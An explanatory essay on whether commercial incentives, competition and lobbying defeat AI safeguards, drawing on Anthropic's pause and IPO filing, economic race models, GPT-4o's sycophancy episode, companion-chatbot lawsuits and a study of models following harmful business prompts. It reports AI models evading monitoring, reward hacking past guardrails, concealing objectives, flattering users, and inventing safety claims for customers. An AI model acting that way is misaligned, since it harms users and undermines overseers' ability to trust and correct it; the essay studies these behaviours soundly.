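# Whether AI safeguards can work when commercial incentives and entrenched interests push the other way

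## What is the argument that profit and power will defeat AI safeguards?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, a company rule against releasing a model until it passes certain tests, or a law that requires developers to report accidents. Safeguards require money or time, or reduce market share. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make most of the decisions about safeguards, and they make their money by selling the models that the safeguards restrain. Some observers conclude that profit and power will defeat the safeguards. Others point to customers who pay for safety, companies that have limited their own freedom to act, and older industries that governments made safer against their will.

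A company might finish training a model and then find in its own tests that the model sometimes gets around the monitoring meant to catch it breaking rules. The company must decide whether to release the model now or wait for a fix, which may take months and may not be possible. While it waits, it earns nothing from the model, and a rival may release one that is just as good.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, were close to this position in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drawing on more than two dozen insiders, reports that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some of those employees feared that executives would choose profit. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements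 that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even at a cost. The insiders were anonymous and the replies were easy to give, so the fears and the replies are both forecasts of what executives will do.

Six days later Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, which is half the lead of a company three months ahead. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

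Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value well beyond $1 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with such large commitments has to keep growing, and it grows by releasing better models.

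### Three kinds of safeguard, and who can switch them off

Technical safeguards include training a model to decline dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring what it does. Several developers added such protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. The developer can weaken these protections at any time, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, can also teach the model itself to bypass guardrails when cheating earns a higher score, a problem Mills describes at both companies.

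Organisational safeguards are rules and bodies inside the company. The most common is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Management can rewrite a framework, but the board can stop management, so final control lies with whoever elects the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that founders and employees together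 can overrule the trust, in which case this safeguard depends on the people it restrains.

External safeguards include laws, liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused), and third-party audits required by law. A company can lobby or sue to change these, but only a legislature, a regulator or a court can lift them. A company can, however, end an audit it agreed to voluntarily. Anthropic's recent practice of embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access is, for now, voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

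### The premises

Pessimists about safeguards reason roughly as follows.

1. Safeguards cost revenue or time.
2. The people who decide on safeguards bear only part of the harm if something goes wrong.
3. Competition punishes a company that pays the cost alone.
4. Those who profit can also weaken the outside checks.
5. With advanced AI, some errors may be impossible to correct.

The argument's conclusion is that safeguards will fail when they matter most. The abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable. For example, a system that can find flaws in software is very valuable to both a security team and a thief. A company therefore tends to give up more by holding back a more dangerous model, and a rule it kept easily for a weak model may become hard to keep for a very strong one.

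The evidence on whether safeguards hurt a company commercially is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced that it was delaying its next AI model, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading in a stock eleven days old is weak evidence, and investors may have been responding to other news. Still, on a simple version of the pessimists' argument, the shares should have fallen immediately.

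The premise about harm rests on the idea of an externality, which is harm that falls on people other than those who decide and profit, as when a factory dumps waste in a river. With AI, the harm to others could be extreme. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the company's warning in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic accident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Shareholders can lose at most what they paid for their shares, so the victims bear any damage beyond what the company and its insurers can pay.

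Executives would share everyone else's fate in a real catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so fear for his own life probably makes him careful to a degree. But each executive would bear only a tiny share of the harm, one life out of more than eight billion, and stands to gain a far larger share of the profits. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The complaint is a little unfair to Anthropic, since a prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, but it is a fair criticism of the law, which provides no similar document for the public.

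Competition can push AI developers to race, which means developing as fast as possible for fear that a rival will get there first, even if they sincerely wish that everybody would slow down. Suppose two developers would both prefer a slower pace. If either slows alone, it loses customers and staff to the other, and the dangerous model arrives at nearly the same date anyway. Economists' race models try to estimate this pressure. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not pace itself (deliberately slow its progress so that safety work can keep up) unless the rest of the industry did too. A month later, it delayed alone. Competition therefore did not rule out a six-week delay, but no developer is yet known to have accepted a delay of six months. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Amodei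 rejects a full stop as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

If markets underprovide safety, the textbook remedy is a rule that binds everyone. Pessimists argue that entrenched interests can obstruct such a rule. These are companies, investor groups or government bodies that gain from present arrangements and have the means to defend them. Companies can spend the money a safeguard would cost on lobbyists, campaign donations and lawyers. An industry may block a law, shape it to suit its own strengths, or slowly win over the regulator (regulatory capture). Amodei has described one such attempt from 2025, a proposal in Washington that would have barred American states from regulating AI without putting any federal law in place of state rules. He publicly opposed it, although it would have spared his AI company regulation.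 His opposition is some evidence against the view that the industry acts as a bloc, though a cynic would answer that companies often endorse regulation in general but resist specific rules.

The last premise is that some errors could be irreversible. Other industries mostly learned safety from accidents, which works only if people notice the accident and survive to write the rules. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", at which point many present methods fail. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour and do a growing share of its safety research, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned (whether they pursue what their makers intend) may decline as a result. This premise is the most speculative of the five. Mowshowitz, though not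 an optimist, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

The speed of AI development makes the problem worse because political institutions move slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, since acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

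### The opposing case

Optimists can accept that all these pressures exist and still deny the conclusion.

Those who think the market can favor safeguards point first to customers. A business that lets a model run its accounts or write its software wants one that follows instructions, admits mistakes and does not delete the database. Much safety research produces these qualities, so for a wide range of harms the safer model is the better product. Cybersecurity became a large industry in this way, once break-ins grew expensive for the firms that suffered them. Companies also compete for staff. Amodei says that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls the strategy a "race to the top". In this account, competition spreads safeguards as well as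 eroding them. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that it leads to safety. If the best company's practices are themselves inadequate, copying them does not make anyone safe, and Anthropic still speeds up the race to build more powerful AI by taking part in it.

A founder who expects pressure from investors can also bind the company in advance by giving votes to people who own no shares, publishing commitments that would be embarrassing to break, or inviting outsiders in. These constraints can work even if they are breakable, provided that breaking them takes time, leaves a record and requires the consent of someone who would not profit from it.

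One costly case supports this view. Anthropic refused to allow the US government every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic had not given way by late October, though it was warning investors that customers might delay or forgo purchases. But the case is also a problem for optimists, because the pressure to drop a safeguard came from a government, and they expect governments to supply the external safeguards.

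The broadest part of the opposing case is that states have disciplined rich, well-connected industries before, including the makers of cars, aircraft and medicines, and many of those industries stayed profitable. A rule that binds every developer also removes the competitive disadvantage of acting alone, which may be why a developer would ask for one. In addition to existing liability, Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or firms they license, and a block on training or deploying models past certain thresholds of ability unless safety has improved to match. Mowshowitz agrees that lawsuits are not enough, because the incentives are misaligned.

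Optimists expect smaller failures to come before irreversible errors and to frighten people into action. There is some support for this in Ortutay's report that pressure on the industry mounted in 2026 after AI models appeared to evade human instructions. The two sides perhaps differ most on whether alarm will lead to binding rules before a much larger failure.

### What it means for a safeguard to work

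Almost any safeguard holds when keeping it requires little sacrifice, so a safeguard should count as working only if it holds when the sacrifice is large. The test is what people do when they have both the power to drop a safeguard and a strong incentive to do so. A framework that has never stood in the way of a profitable release has neither passed nor failed this test. A safeguard has not held if the company keeps the rule's name but lowers its threshold just before a launch.

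The test concerns willingness, but a safeguard also has to work. A filter that stays on despite all commercial pressure but misses half the dangerous requests has a technical fault, which more money and research might fix. The pessimists' argument is about cases where people know what would reduce the danger but are unwilling to do it.

They make two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that safeguards cannot work, because profit and power will wear them down whatever the laws and company structures are. The weak claim is that safeguards will not work unless someone changes the incentives companies face. The five premises support the weak claim fairly well. They do not establish the strong one, because they describe the direction of several pressures but not their size. For example, a company that bears a third of the harm it causes will spend too little on safety, but it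 may still spend a lot.

The strong claim also requires its premises to hold under every arrangement people could realistically set up, but several of them depend on which arrangements are in place. Liability and compulsory insurance put the cost of harm back on the people who make the decisions. A rule that binds all competitors removes the disadvantage of being the only company to pay for safeguards, at least within the borders where it applies. Laws on lobbying, and regulators with their own budgets and staff, make outside checks harder to weaken. The cost of a given safeguard is an empirical question, and cheaper methods would lower it. Whether some AI errors are beyond correction is also an empirical question, but the answer depends largely on the technology, and experiment is the worst way to find out because it could cause such an error.

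A single safeguard that held despite a substantial loss would seem to refute the strong claim, and Anthropic's refusal to the Department of War looks like an example. Pessimists can reply that the company did not stand to lose enough. If they say this about every safeguard that holds, their claim becomes impossible to disprove, since one can always imagine a larger loss. It is still sensible to ask how much pressure a particular safeguard can bear and how much it will meet. Losing the US government as a customer is serious, but giving up the lead in a race that investors value in trillions of dollars would be a larger loss.

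## When does selling AI reward safety, and when does it reward harm?

A company that cares only about profit adopts a safeguard when the safeguard saves or earns it more than it costs. The saving is the company's own share of the harm, which is usually much smaller than the whole. In symbols, the company adopts if

s × p × H + G > C

Here H is the size of the harm, and p is how much the safeguard reduces its probability. The share of the harm that the company would bear, through damages, fines, repairs and lost customers, is s. G is the profit on any sales the safeguard brings in, and C is the safeguard's cost.

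Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of harm. On average it prevents $200 million of harm, so society comes out $150 million ahead. A company that would bear 10% of the harm saves only $20 million, so it declines, even if its executives agree with every number. At 25% the saving equals the cost, and above that the company buys the safeguard out of self-interest. At a 10% share, the safeguard would still pay for itself if it brought in another $30 million in profit from customers who choose the product because it is safer.

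G can also be negative. A filter that blocks dangerous requests will block some harmless ones, and irritated users may leave. If the safeguard in the example also reduced profit by $50 million, the company would have to bear half the harm before the safeguard was worth adopting.

The share s of the harm H that a company pays for tends to shrink as H grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A company with $2 billion in assets can cover 10% of a $20 billion accident but only 1% of a $200 billion one. It loses the same $2 billion in both cases, although the second accident does ten times as much harm. Liability law and compulsory insurance can raise s, but only up to a limit.

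The probability p is a guess, often made by someone with a product to launch, and it is hard to disprove before an accident. If executives put the chance of the accident at 0.1% instead of 1%, their estimate of the expected harm falls to $20 million, and even a company that would bear all of that harm declines to pay for the safeguard.

### Which harms customers punish

Customers push a company towards safety when they suffer the harm themselves, notice it, and can trace it to the product. Many everyday AI failures meet these conditions. A firm whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier or leaks client records finds out fairly soon and can cancel its contract with the AI company. For errors like these, s is high, and a reputation for reliability wins sales.

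Customers have less reason to punish harm to third parties. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing scam letters is satisfied with the product, and the victims aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Buyers also struggle to punish a risk of rare disasters, because the disasters usually haven't happened yet. A product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, so its record will probably look the same as that of a product with no such risk.

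The market rewards harm when customers enjoy what harms them. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan, for example, gets better ratings than one that points out the flaws, at least until the business fails. Even then, the owner may blame the economy instead of the chatbot.

### A model of who pays for safety

Economic theory is more informative about everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider rents a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly in the basic version, but an extension that makes it liable gives similar results.

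The participants move in four steps. The provider decides how much safety training to do, each firm bargains with it over the access fee, the firms decide how much safety training to add with their own data, and finally they compete for customers. Each participant maximises profit and foresees the later steps. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b is the penalty for accidents and β is how quickly more data helps. The first thousand examples of good behaviour therefore do much more than the next thousand.

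Competing firms invest more in safety than would be most profitable for their industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry, because its rivals lose them. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms, moderately similar products and β equal to 1, the competitive level of safety is about 50% above the level that would maximise joint profits. But adding competitors sometimes reduces total investment in safety, because it lowers each firm's profits and therefore its return on safety.

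The provider has the opposite problem. Its training benefits every firm at once, and a safer model commands a higher fee, so it has some reason to invest. But it must do the training before the fees are settled, and bargaining then leaves it only part of the gain. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the fee is a flat subscription, and the provider's data carries over to the firms' tasks at half strength (an exponent of 0.5), the provider uses roughly a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still do some training of their own. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more, but Tsoy finds that they don't do so when they negotiate separately.

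The formulas also imply that while the firms still train their own models, extra effort by the provider doesn't make the finished chatbot safer, because it only replaces the firms' effort. An audit rule for the provider therefore improves the chatbot only if it demands more than the firms would have reached by themselves. A strict enough standard for the finished chatbot raises total investment, but very strict rules can make the model unprofitable and drive the provider from the market.

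Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and studies only smaller errors that more data can reduce. The main measure of welfare also omits harm to consumers from accidents, so competing firms that invest "too much" in safety by the standard of industry profit may still invest far too little for the public. The result for providers is more worrying for frontier developers. If a provider underinvests in preventing errors that its customers would pay to avoid, it has even less commercial reason to prevent disasters that would mostly harm people other than its customers.

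### When the buyer wants a less careful model

In Tsoy's supply chain, firms want safe models because accidents cost them money. But some businesses make more money when a model fails to protect the people it talks to. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how models behave when working for such a business. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail, each with a catalogue whose highest-margin products could do the most harm. They ran every scenario with five versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. These ranged from a request for neutral help to an instruction to treat revenue as the only metric and leave out any warning that might delay a purchase.

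One AI model played the customer, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the customer) to 10 (it fully complied with harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. Under commercial pressure, six of the eight tested models failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of scenarios.

| Model | Severe failures in healthcare | Severe failures overall |
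|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 41% |

The average score was 1.08, almost the minimum, with neutral instructions and about six times as high with the harshest ones. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Gemini 3 Pro told a diabetic that a sugary supplement was perfectly safe. In about 500 conversations that scored 5 or more, Petrova and Burden counted 124 cases of invented safety claims and 37 in which the model steered people away from doctors. In five, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse but went ahead anyway.

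*The Missing Red Line* is named for its finding that the models did not become more careful as the stakes rose. In five of the eight models, compliance was somewhat higher in the more dangerous scenarios.

Few real companies would write instructions as crude as the harshest version, but some models failed under much milder ones. Told only to highlight premium options where appropriate, Grok 4.1 coached an influencer with 500,000 followers to promote a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin. The conversations were simulated, and newer versions have since replaced the leading models, so the percentages describe only the versions tested. The judge was also the model that got the perfect score, so it may have favoured itself. Petrova and Burden checked its scores against human raters, found a correlation of 0.84, and estimated its bias towards itself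 at a negligible 0.01 points.

The most likely explanation for the failures is that developers had trained these models mainly to resist malicious users. That training did not carry over to these cases, where the user was the potential victim and the pressure came from the business paying for the model. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial product at the time, shows that training can cover such cases without the developer having to leave the market. But the safeguard protects only the people who happen to be talking to that model. A supplement seller who finds Claude too scrupulous can pay for Grok instead, or download an open-weight model and modify it.

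### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using reward signals to score each answer. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

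OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results, people liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

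Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company, and that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily. A launch decision based on these figures counts G in the formula above but leaves out the harm. The missing test for sycophancy would not have been very expensive either, since Anthropic had built one in 2022.

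The quick correction gives some support to optimists about markets, but it removed only the crudest flattery. Users complained loudly that the model was praising absurd ideas, and OpenAI started a full rollback within four days. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. However, the restored version was also too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. The company kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding, and the milder flattery stayed in the default product until August.

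Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot caused the crisis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may well lead to heavy use as well as result from it. Either way, a company that measures its success by heavy use is maximising something associated with distress.

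In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions. Outside psychiatrists judged it better at recognising mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI loosened its safeguards somewhat but did not bring back the old behaviour as the default. It let customers choose a friendlier personality and announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations.

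### Companion chatbots and the courts

When customers enjoy a harmful product, someone else has to make the company bear more of the harm. Bereaved families did this in court over companion chatbots, which imitate friends, lovers or fictional characters. The best-known case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after sexualised conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In another case, a chatbot allegedly told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of these suits. The companies disclosed no terms and admitted no liability.

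Character.AI announced its main safeguard after lawsuits had begun. The first wrongful death suit dated from 2024, and in October 2025 the company said it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended chats with its characters and would introduce age checks. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to legal and regulatory pressure. Similarly, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its protections could weaken in long conversations, and it later added alerts for parents. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

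Character.AI's safeguards seem to have had some effect. Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, parts of which became public in October 2026, alleges that its chatbots encouraged people to starve or injure themselves in 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behaviour after the company had added protections and could not. This is weak evidence that the protections work, since it comes from one journalist's attempt.

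Before the lawsuits, Character.AI was rewarded commercially for being less cautious than Google. According to the families' lawyers, its two founders left Google in 2021 because Google refused to release a chatbot they had built there. They released one themselves, it became popular, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought them back.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company told the court that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). The filings therefore don't strongly support the claim that lawsuits over its harms ruined the company, or that safeguards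 did.

A bankrupt company has little money to pay for further harm, and its buyer may take control of its safeguards. Lawsuits had led Character.AI to limit minors' use of its product but had not required it to keep those limits. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that forty state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them.

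### Advertising

A chatbot funded by subscriptions has to be good enough that people pay for it. If advertising funds it instead, the company earns more when people use the chatbot more, and advertisers are also customers, who may want its answers to favour their products. OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans.

Before introducing ads, OpenAI announced safeguards in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised to stop ads from influencing answers, label and separate them, keep conversations private from advertisers, and always offer a way to avoid ads. It kept ads away from accounts it believed belonged to minors and from the topics of health, mental health and politics. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

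That last promise is narrower than it looks, because a company can pursue daily visits without measuring minutes. The memo of October 2025 set a target for daily users, and each conversation gives OpenAI another opportunity to show an ad. The promise does rule out the most notorious metric of the social media business, and OpenAI will be embarrassed if documents ever show that it broke the promise, but outsiders cannot easily check what its engineers optimise.

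ChatGPT's advertising business has grown fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that it reached an annualized rate of $1 billion within 200 days. In early December, after Cyber Monday, the company's finance chief gave a rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Holiday shopping temporarily raises ad revenue, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. At that rate, a year's ad revenue would be forty times the cost of the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example, and a rule that cut ad revenue by a tenth would cost $200 million a year.

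So far, the separation between ads and answers appears to be built into the product. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and a separate one that reads the conversation and selects ads. This also benefits OpenAI because a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the answer, and safeguards that make engineering easier tend to last. In March, OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it published no figures with the claim.

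Mixing ads into the answers would be more dangerous. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examined twelve models instructed to recommend sponsored products, and found that users could remove the effect in every one by adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words). This is easy to do, but people have to suspect that they need it, and it did not settle the case of harmful sponsored products. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that users can overlook sponsored recommendations inside a chatbot's reply even when they are disclosed, so labels may not be enough either.

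That paper also contains the best argument for allowing some ads. In its economic model, a platform redesigns its plans when its advertising is limited. The limit makes the product less annoying but also removes revenue that had paid for better quality, so a complete ban may not be best for users. This trade-off matters for people who cannot afford a subscription. But it concerns only how pleasant and capable the product is, and a harm that users don't notice would not affect their choices.

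### Does safety sell?

The case that selling AI rewards safety rests mainly on business customers and the appeal of a trusted brand. Businesses have the means to test several products before buying, and they have lawyers who worry about leaks. Tsoy's provider can charge such customers more for a safer model. Trust can also attract ordinary users. Search Engine Journal reported that when OpenAI began testing ads, Anthropic was marketing its refusal to run them and Google was keeping them out of its Gemini assistant. Anthropic's large revenue shows that a company can advertise its caution and prosper, but not that the caution attracted customers, since its models were also among the most capable on sale.

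Refusing ads also costs some companies more than others. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing, and it must cover the cost of their conversations. A developer with fewer free users gives up less money by refusing ads and earns the same reputation for it.

The evidence against the claim comes from cases where the safer model satisfies customers less. ChatGPT users preferred the flattering version in tests, and some resented its safer successor. Selling to businesses does not solve this problem, because a business cares about harm to itself. A bank wants an agent that will not lose the bank's money, but it might be happy with one that talks pensioners into expensive funds, provided nobody complains to a regulator. The models that failed in Petrova and Burden's scenarios were doing what their business customer had asked.

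Customers can reward only the safety they can see. They can check whether a chatbot carries ads by opening it, and a company can learn whether an agent is reliable by using it for a month. But buyers can't tell from ordinary use whether a developer has cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. A developer that spends $50 million on that reduction looks no safer to them than a rival that spent the money on a faster model.

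## Does competition between AI developers lead them to cut safety?

A developer that spends its money on making its AI faster instead of safer may reach the next big advance before its rivals. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this race to estimate how much safety the competitors would give up. Most imply that competition lowers safety, but they differ on how much, and on whether the competitors could stop this by themselves.

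### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

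A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

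s = μ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know more. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

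| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does more information, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, so it takes less care as the runner-up gets closer. Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that actual leads are small enough to make the leader reckless.

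As an exception to the rule about the number of teams, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters much more than cutting corners (a large μ) and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

### How many competitors are too many?

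Money and chips that a company uses for speed are not available for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, firms race to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

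When more than a critical number of firms compete, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms racing to build it. Suppose a company believes that AGI, built the way the industry is likely to build it, has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and would prefer that nobody built it. If the company quits, its rivals carry on and the danger hardly changes, but the company loses its chance of winning, so it stays in the race. Dziuda gives this explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. It would explain how executives can sincerely warn of extinction while investing billions, and why some of them ask for regulation.

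A firm can also make the race safer by credibly committing to slower and safer development. Its rivals are then in less danger of losing soon, so they can move some resources from speed to safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can leave every firm better off, including the one that made the commitment. But a firm that has only announced a slowdown would still like to go fast in secret, and rivals who suspect this have little reason to respond.

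The critical number of firms also affects whether restricting computing power would improve safety. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it more dangerous when many firms compete, but safer when few do, because the firms then spend enough of the extra on precautions. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

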